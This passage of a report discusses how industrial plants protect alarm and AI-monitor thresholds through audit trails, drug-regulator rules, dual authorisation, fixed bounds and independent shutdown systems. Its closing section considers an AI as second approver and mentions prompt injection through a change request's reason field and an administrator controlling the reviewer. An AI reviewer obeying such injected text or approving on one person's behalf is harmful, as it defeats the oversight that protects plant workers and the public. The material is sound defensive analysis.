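A larger gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't cover whether the data entering the detector are true. A proof can show that the detector's calculation was correct even when someone has falsified a temperature reading. Ramanan and colleagues assume that false readings will seldom suppress an alarm, and leave a formal limit on how often this happens to future work. They also exclude slow attacks that require control of equipment for weeks or months. However, slow manipulation defeated the detectors in Kravchik and colleagues' experiments, and an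 insider may well have access for that long.

The system also assumes a fixed threshold, so it does not suit a monitor that resets its own. It can prove only that a company used the agreed threshold, which may have been too high from the start.

### What drug regulators require

Drug manufacturing has some of the most developed rules on audit trails, because regulators often have only the records to show that a batch was made properly. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails for the electronic records it covers. When someone changes a value, the old one must remain readable.

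The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these duties partly through public warning letters. One letter, reproduced in Ofni Systems' *Warning letter no audit trail function was enabled*, concerned laboratory software in which analysts could delete files from a folder called "Test". The folder had no audit trail, so the company could not establish which tests had been run, who had run them or when the files had been deleted. The FDA objected to the missing audit trail itself and did not have to show that any deleted result was bad.

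At another company, the audit trail worked but nobody had read it closely. According to a second letter reproduced by Ofni Systems, FDA investigators found at least six deleted tests in the audit trails of two instruments used for sterile products. When the company looked further, it found 25. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* describes a laboratory where all staff shared an account that could change and delete files. Its managers had failed to review an audit trail before releasing a batch, a failure the FDA had already criticised in 2017.

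These two letters cite an older rule, 21 CFR 211.68, which requires companies to ensure that only authorised staff change production and control records. This rule is more relevant to altered thresholds than Part 11, since a production record can include process limits. It is still in use. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations records refusal* reports a similar finding against a company whose drugs the FDA placed on an import alert in April 2026.

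The FDA's demands after such findings resemble the protections a plant would want for its alarm settings. It has asked companies to list the administrator privileges and the state of the audit trail on each system (*FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*). It has also asked one company how it would separate laboratory testing staff from those with administrator rights (*FDA issues Warning Letter due to severe Violations of Data Integrity*).

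Most of these cases come from laboratories, where staff may be tempted to delete failed tests. But Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data* reports that the FDA has used the same methods on the production floor, where data from a machine's control screen exposed false batch records. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) advises companies to check that their contracts with AI suppliers cover data integrity, validation and change management. These contracts could require suppliers to report a new decision threshold before it takes effect.

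The European Union's equivalent for computer systems, Annex 11 of its manufacturing guidelines, dates from 2011. It asks companies to consider, based on risk, whether to keep an audit trail, and to document the reason when someone changes or deletes relevant data. Maruccia's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22* describes a July 2025 draft revision that expands the annex from 5 pages to 19. The European Commission published a draft of a new Annex 22, on AI, the same day.

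Neither new text is in force. The group revising Annex 11 has sorted about 2,900 comments but still has to review them in detail, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*. The EU's medicines agency, EMA (2026), told industry representatives in February that Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments. EMA held an expert workshop on Annex 22 in the summer, and EMA's minutes of June 2026 give early 2027 as the publication date. Until then, a European drug plant with an AI monitor has to work from a five-page guideline that predates such systems.

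### Guidance and law for other plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other agencies in seven countries gives the most specific advice on AI for plants in general. It recommends that plants keep a known-good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when a system needs maintenance or restoration from a backup. It also recommends logging AI systems under a separate identity from people and ordinary machines, which would let a reviewer tell an automatic threshold update from an engineer's edit.

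The guidance is voluntary. According to the guidance, international technical standards for AI are written mainly for office IT, which leaves a plant with little to cite when it negotiates with a supplier. The advice on thresholds is broad and does not list the fields that a record of a changed decision threshold should contain.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A monitor on a chemical reactor is not on that list, although product-safety law could still bring it into the category.

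These duties do not apply yet. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025 medicines regulation* gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include those utilities, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Six months may also be too short. If a raised threshold hides a fault that occurs once every two years, the company could lawfully delete the record of the change long before anyone has a reason to look for it.

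## Dual authorisation and other limits on one person's power to change a threshold

Under dual authorisation, a change to a threshold takes effect only when two authorised people approve it. This can prevent a change that an audit trail would reveal only afterwards. Security staff also call it two-person control, and banks call it the four-eyes principle. It takes up staff time and can delay an urgent response, and experiments on how much a second person adds have had mixed results. A plant can also limit one person's power without requiring a second person, for example by fixing the highest value that a threshold can take.

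### One change, from request to release

Suppose a data scientist wants to raise the decision threshold of the reactor's AI monitor from 0.80 to 0.83 because of false alarms. Under dual authorisation, the change could go through these steps:

1. The data scientist enters a request with the setting, the model version, the old and new values, and the reason.
2. The data scientist runs three months of past readings and the plant's 100 stored faults through the monitor at both thresholds. At 0.83, false alarms fall from 90 to 40, and the monitor reports 79 of the stored faults instead of 84.
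3. A control engineer who had no part in the request repeats the test, examines the five faults that the monitor would now miss, and approves or rejects the change.
4. The software checks that both people approved exactly the same request and that the threshold in force is still 0.80. It then installs 0.83.
5. The engineer reads the threshold back from the running monitor and runs the stored faults again, expecting 79 reports.

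The five missed faults matter more than the totals. They may be blockages that the ordinary alarm at 160 °C would catch in time, or slow ones that nothing else at the plant detects. The engineer should also choose the test data independently, because the requester could pick three quiet months.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures, includes similar steps. It calls for skilled staff to analyse a change before it takes effect and to verify the affected protections afterwards. A stricter option is to analyse the change in a separate test environment, looking for malice as well as flaws. The catalogue covers security and privacy, so a plant also has to assess how the change affects the process.

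*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide from CISA, the FBI and other US agencies, recommends engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, followed by formal authorisation from management. It also recommends a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change, so that the plant can return to the old settings.

The match in step 4 has to be exact. Otherwise, the data scientist could change 0.83 to 0.88 after the engineer had approved it. Software can prevent this by computing a digital fingerprint of the whole request and attaching each approval to that fingerprint. Changing even one digit produces a different fingerprint, which invalidates the approvals.

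Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One request might raise the threshold to 0.83 while another increases the number of consecutive high scores required before the monitor reports a fault. Each change could pass its own test, yet together they might hide most short blockages. Each request should therefore list the related settings, and its approvals should lapse if any of those settings change before release.

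### Separated duties and later signatures

Plants often have arrangements that resemble dual authorisation but still let one person act alone. Separation of duties divides a task between people. For example, an engineer proposes a threshold, a manager approves it and a technician installs it. If the technician's account can install any value, the technician can still enter one that nobody proposed. Other plants ask a supervisor to sign a list of the week's changes every Friday, by which time a threshold raised on Monday has been in force for four days.

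| Arrangement | Can one person put an unapproved threshold into force? |
|---|---|
| Separation of duties on paper | Yes, anyone whose account can install it |
| Second signature afterwards | Yes, until the review |
| Dual authorisation enforced by software | Only by controlling both accounts or getting round the software |

Separating duties is still useful because it gives each person less power to misuse and makes the others' work easier to check. It also complements dual authorisation. An administrator who manages accounts should not be one of the two approvers, because that person could create a second account or reset a colleague's password and then give both approvals.

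A second person's signature after the change is better than none and much less burdensome than one beforehand. It is probably enough for a change that can do no harm within a week, such as a new threshold on an alarm for low stocks of a spare part.

### What the rules require

NIST lists dual authorisation for privileged commands and for changes to a system. Two qualified people must approve and implement each change. Both must have the skills to judge whether it is correct, and both are accountable for it, so a manager who approves engineers' changes without checking them would not meet the description.

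Each organisation decides which commands and changes, if any, need two approvals. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, marks automated enforcement of access rules as part of NIST's recommended set for high-impact systems. It does not mark dual authorisation for changes this way, which suggests that NIST treats it as optional.

IEC 62443, the main international standard for the security of industrial control systems, has four security levels. Level 1 is meant to stop casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 to stop skilled and highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. According to *IEC 62443 3-3*, a summary in TU Wien's research data repository, dual approval is required only at level 4, for actions that could seriously affect an industrial process. IEC (2019) explains that Part 3-3 defines what a control system must be able to do but leaves open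 which level a plant should aim for. A plant could therefore buy a level 4 system without ever turning on dual approval.

The levels are a poor guide to the risk from insiders. A small chemical works may reasonably decide that no foreign government would attack it and choose level 2. But its own engineers need no special skills or resources to raise an alarm threshold. Dual approval is one of the few measures that would stop them.

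OSHA's management-of-change rule does not specify how many people must approve a change, and its guidance accepts a single reviewer for minor changes. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, lets a plant keep running with part of its safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis finds that other measures reduce the risk enough. This requirement applies regardless of who approves the bypass.

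The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control. The requirement does not cover AI systems that monitor industrial plants.

The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partners recommends keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions and putting the recommendations of advisory AI systems through the plant's existing change procedure. It does not call for two approvals either, so the existing procedure determines whether a new decision threshold needs one approver or two.

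### How much a second reviewer can add

The share of bad changes that two reviewers let through is the share that the first one misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second one also misses. Suppose a large plant makes 200 threshold changes a month, of which ten are bad:

| Review | Bad changes that get through | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who misses 10% | 10% | 1 a month |
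| Two independent reviewers, who each miss 10% | 1% | 1 every ten months |
| Two reviewers, the second of whom misses 60% of what the first missed | 6% | 1 every seven weeks |
| Two reviewers who rely on each other: the first misses 25%, and the second misses 40% of those | 10% | 1 a month |

Reviewers are rarely independent of each other. Two engineers with the same training may both assume that a temperature probe is accurate, and if both look at the same chart, neither will notice a fault that the chart doesn't show. In the last row, the first reviewer is less careful because somebody else will check, so the plant pays for a second review for no benefit.

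The calculation also assumes that both reviewers check the same thing. A data scientist and a control engineer are a sensible pair to review a change to an AI monitor because they have different knowledge. But if the data scientist checks only the model and the engineer checks only the process, each part of the change gets only one review. This gives better coverage than a single reviewer would, but does not come close to achieving the 1% in the table.

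A saboteur can design a threshold change to look reasonable. Dual authorisation then helps by forcing the saboteur to deceive or recruit a colleague, which takes effort and risks exposure. It adds no protection against an administrator who controls both accounts, because that person can give both approvals.

If one administrator can switch off dual authorisation for an hour, raise the threshold and switch the rule back on, the plant still relies on that person's honesty. Turning the rule off, adding an approver and resetting an approver's login should therefore all need two people. NIST also lists dual authorisation for deleting backups, which would stop one administrator from destroying the plant's copy of the old settings.

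### Experiments on double-checking by nurses

Hospitals have studied double-checking more than most workplaces have, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) asked 43 pairs of nurses to treat a simulated patient and planted two errors, a vial of the wrong medicine and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. All of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. With so few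 pairs, chance could explain the difference in detecting the wrong dose.

Pairs of nurses reliably caught the wrong vial but usually missed the wrong dose, which was an error of calculation. The wrong vial resembles an engineer typing 172 °C when the form says 162 °C. The wrong dose is closer to a decision threshold that matches its form but is too high. Software can check an entered value against the form on its own, so a plant needs a second person mainly to check whether the value on the form is right.

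In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses on the wards of an Australian children's hospital. Where hospital policy required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be. Required double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

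When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. They may have done so when they were unsure and a second opinion was most useful, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

These results apply only partly to plants. Nurses check many doses in a shift, often in a hurry, while an engineer may review a few threshold changes a week and can test each one on past data. But nurses can check a dose against the prescription, and engineers have no equivalent correct value for a decision threshold. The finding about independence probably still applies. If the request form opens with the data scientist's chart and the words "no significant effect", the engineer is prompted in the same way as the second nurse. On a better form, the engineer would enter the number of stored faults detected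 before seeing the data scientist's result.

### Experiments on collusion

Hospital studies concern honest mistakes, so the closest evidence on dishonesty comes from laboratory games. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had two players each roll a die in private and report the result, one after the other. Both players earned money if the numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, compared with the 17% or so expected from honest reporting. They lied less when one player had less to gain.

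Schickora (2011) tested the principle more directly in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, in which participants played officials who could accept bribes. Requiring two officials to decide together increased corruption.

Both experiments used small sums, and the participants risked neither their jobs nor prison. Few engineers would help a colleague damage a reactor for sums that small, but milder collusion is much easier to imagine. If a nuisance alarm keeps interrupting two engineers on the same night shift, each has a reason to approve the other's looser threshold, and neither would think it dishonest. The results on shared gains suggest choosing an approver whose own work does not get easier when the alarm sounds less often.

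NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Suppose eight colleagues can approve an engineer's request, and one is an accomplice who would approve anything. An engineer who can choose the approver can always get a bad change through. If software chooses at random, the request has a one in eight chance of reaching the accomplice and otherwise goes to someone who may question it. This protection fails if the engineer can withdraw the request and resubmit it until it reaches the accomplice.

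### Emergencies and the one-person override

Waiting for a second approval can be dangerous. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response, and the zero trust guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable".

Most emergency actions shouldn't need two people. One operator should always be able to open the cooling valve, stop the feed or shut the reactor down. Loosening a threshold is rarely as urgent, because an operator can acknowledge an alarm without changing the temperature at which it sounds. An exception might be a failed probe that triggers the same false alarm every few seconds and drowns out the real ones.

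For such cases, a plant can let one person override the rule. NIST describes an audited override that only certain roles can use, under conditions the organisation defines beforehand. *IEC 62443 3-3* includes a supervisor's override from level 3 upwards, which lasts for a set time or a set sequence of events. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* mentions "break-glass" accounts, which are short-lived, strictly audited and used only in an emergency.

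At the reactor, the shift supervisor might override the rule at 03:10 and mute the failed probe's alarm. The software would immediately alert the operations manager and a colleague outside the control room. After two hours, the alarm would come back unless a second person had approved an extension. The next working day, an engineer who was not on the shift would review what happened and judge whether the override was necessary.

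The alert has to reach someone the person using the override cannot remove from the recipient list. If the override expires during an emergency, a false alarm could return, which would make the emergency worse. A warning 15 minutes before expiry would give the supervisor time to find a second approver.

The number of overrides is worth monitoring. Two a year are probably for real emergencies, but if there are thirty a month, staff are probably using the override to avoid the normal procedure, perhaps because approvals take too long. In that case, the remedy may be faster approval, since stricter override rules would not shorten the delay.

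### Sites with one operator

Suppose each review takes 20 minutes. The large plant, with 200 threshold changes a month, would need about 67 hours for second reviews, or around 40% of one full-time job. A small water utility with four changes a month would need only 80 minutes, but it may have nobody to do the reviews. It may have one operator on duty, and the only other person who knows the system may be the supplier.

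Dual authorisation is also impossible where staff share a login, as EPA inspectors found they did at some water systems, because two approvals from the account "operator" could both come from one person. Such a utility should introduce individual accounts first, which would make its audit trail more useful too.

A utility with individual accounts could ask an operator at a neighbouring utility to act as second approver. The neighbour would know less about the plant but could still question a request to halve the usual threshold for a chlorine alarm. The approval should use a channel that cannot carry commands to the controllers, so that it does not give intruders another way in. A supplier could also approve changes, but suppliers often have administrator access already, so their staff might be able to both make a change and approve it.

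Where no second person is available to approve a change, a delay can provide some of the same protection. The operator enters a new threshold, the software notifies the utility's manager or a board member, and the change takes effect after 24 hours unless somebody objects. A person who isn't an engineer can at least ask why the operator is changing the overflow alarm threshold. An intruder using the operator's account would have to wait a day, during which the real operator might see the notice.

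The utility can also reserve the procedure for the few thresholds that protect people, such as those for chlorine in the outgoing water and the level in a tank that can overflow. Approvers would lose patience if every change to a pump's nuisance alarm needed two approvals.

### The physical switch on a controller

Many PLCs have a switch that blocks remote programming when it is in the run position. The FBI, CISA and other agencies advise plants to move the switch out of that position only while updating the controller and to move it back immediately afterwards. While the switch is in the run position, an intruder with a stolen administrator account cannot load a new project file remotely, even with forged approvals.

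The switch does not stop an insider who can reach the cabinet. Depending on the controller, it may also leave some values open to change, because operators still have to adjust setpoints while the process runs. If the controller stores an alarm threshold among those values, someone could change it with the switch in the run position. The zero trust guide recommends separate read and write permissions for individual values in a controller, which could prevent this. The switch does not protect a threshold stored on an alarm server or in the configuration of an AI monitor.

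Some controllers have protection that engineers set in the programming software. The agencies recommend this too, but an intruder with the right administrator account may be able to turn it off, and can't do that with a physical switch. However, a physical switch means somebody has to drive to an unstaffed pumping station to update its controller, so a utility with 50 stations will be tempted to leave the switches in the remote position.

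### Fixed outer bounds

A plant can let one engineer adjust a threshold within a range that the engineer cannot change. Suppose a reactor heats up by 1 °C a minute when its cooling fails. With the alarm at 160 °C and the trip point at 175 °C, operators have 15 minutes to act between the alarm and the trip. If the software accepts no alarm threshold above 165 °C, they will always have at least 10 minutes, even if somebody raises the threshold a degree at a time over several months.

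Bounds are also good at catching slips. This one would reject the engineer's 172 °C, and an upper bound of 1 on the AI monitor's decision threshold would reject an 8 typed instead of 0.8. At Oldsmar, a maximum of a few hundred parts per million would have rejected a dose of 11,100, whoever entered it.

Bounds on the threshold still let an engineer move it to the edge of the range without asking anyone, and they do not limit the other settings. For example, with the threshold at 165 °C and an on-delay of ten minutes, the alarm would sound only as the reactor reached its trip point. The delay, deadband and suppression rule therefore need their own bounds. Retraining an AI monitor can change which faults it reports even if its decision threshold stays within bounds, so the monitor must also report a minimum number of faults from a stored collection. The person who retrains the monitor must not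 be able to edit that collection.

If the bounds are in the same file as the threshold, anyone who can edit the threshold can also edit the bounds. Dual authorisation suits changes to the bounds because they should be rare, perhaps once a year when the plant introduces a new product. People can keep giving careful approval much more easily twice a year than 200 times a month.

### A shutdown system independent of the AI

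If every alarm threshold and every AI monitor at the reactor fails, the safety system should still stop the feed at 175 °C. It can do so only if it has its own temperature probe, controller and valve, and none of them accepts commands from the AI monitor. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the other.

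CISA recommends something similar for AI that takes an active part in running a plant. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to its ordinary automation, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required standard of performance or safety. These thresholds need the same protection as others, since loosening one would keep a failing AI in control for longer.

An independent shutdown covers only the dangers its designers measured. The reactor's shutdown responds to temperature, so it would not respond to a slow leak or a contaminated product. It also acts late, and each trip interrupts production, which gives staff a reason to bypass it, as the operators at Bayer did with their interlocks. The intruders who installed Triton had reached the safety controllers, so the trip point and any bypass of it need at least as much protection as the alarm threshold.

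Some processes have no safe way to stop. A water utility that shuts down its pumps, for example, can lose pressure and contaminate its supply. Such plants depend more on early warning, so a loosened alarm is more dangerous for them.

### Whether an AI reviewer could be the second approver

An AI reviewer would be available at 03:10 and would check the two-hundredth request of the month as carefully as the first. It could rerun the stored faults at the new threshold, check the value against the form and search old maintenance notes for a fault that scored between 0.80 and 0.83. For a utility with one operator, it might be the only second reviewer available at night.

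Under the existing rules, an AI system would not count as one of the two approvers. NIST requires two individuals who are accountable for the change, and nobody can hold software accountable. CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. Models that fabricate less would weaken CISA's objection more than the objection based on accountability.

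Even a capable AI reviewer would not guarantee independent approval, because somebody administers it. If the administrator who proposes a threshold can also edit the reviewer's instructions or replace its model, one person controls both approvals. A requester without that access might try prompt injection by writing instructions to the reviewer in the request's reason field. If the reviewer learned what is normal from the same contaminated data as the monitor, it would probably accept the same faults.

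An AI agent may also request a threshold change. A second copy of the same model would have the same blind spots, so its approval would add little protection. Any loosening of a threshold that an agent proposes should require a person's approval, even if other software has reviewed it.

A safer arrangement would let the AI reviewer block a change but never approve one. If two human reviewers together miss 6% of bad changes and the AI reviewer catches half of those, the share that gets through falls to 3%. An intruder who took over the AI reviewer could delay changes but not approve them, and the emergency override would still be available if a delay became dangerous.

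The gain from adding an AI reviewer depends on the human reviewers staying as careful as before. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it. If the engineer approves whatever the AI reviewer has not blocked, the plant effectively has only one reviewer. Hiding the AI's verdict until the engineer has entered a decision would make this less likely, for the same reason that a nurse double-checking a dose should calculate it before hearing the first nurse's answer.
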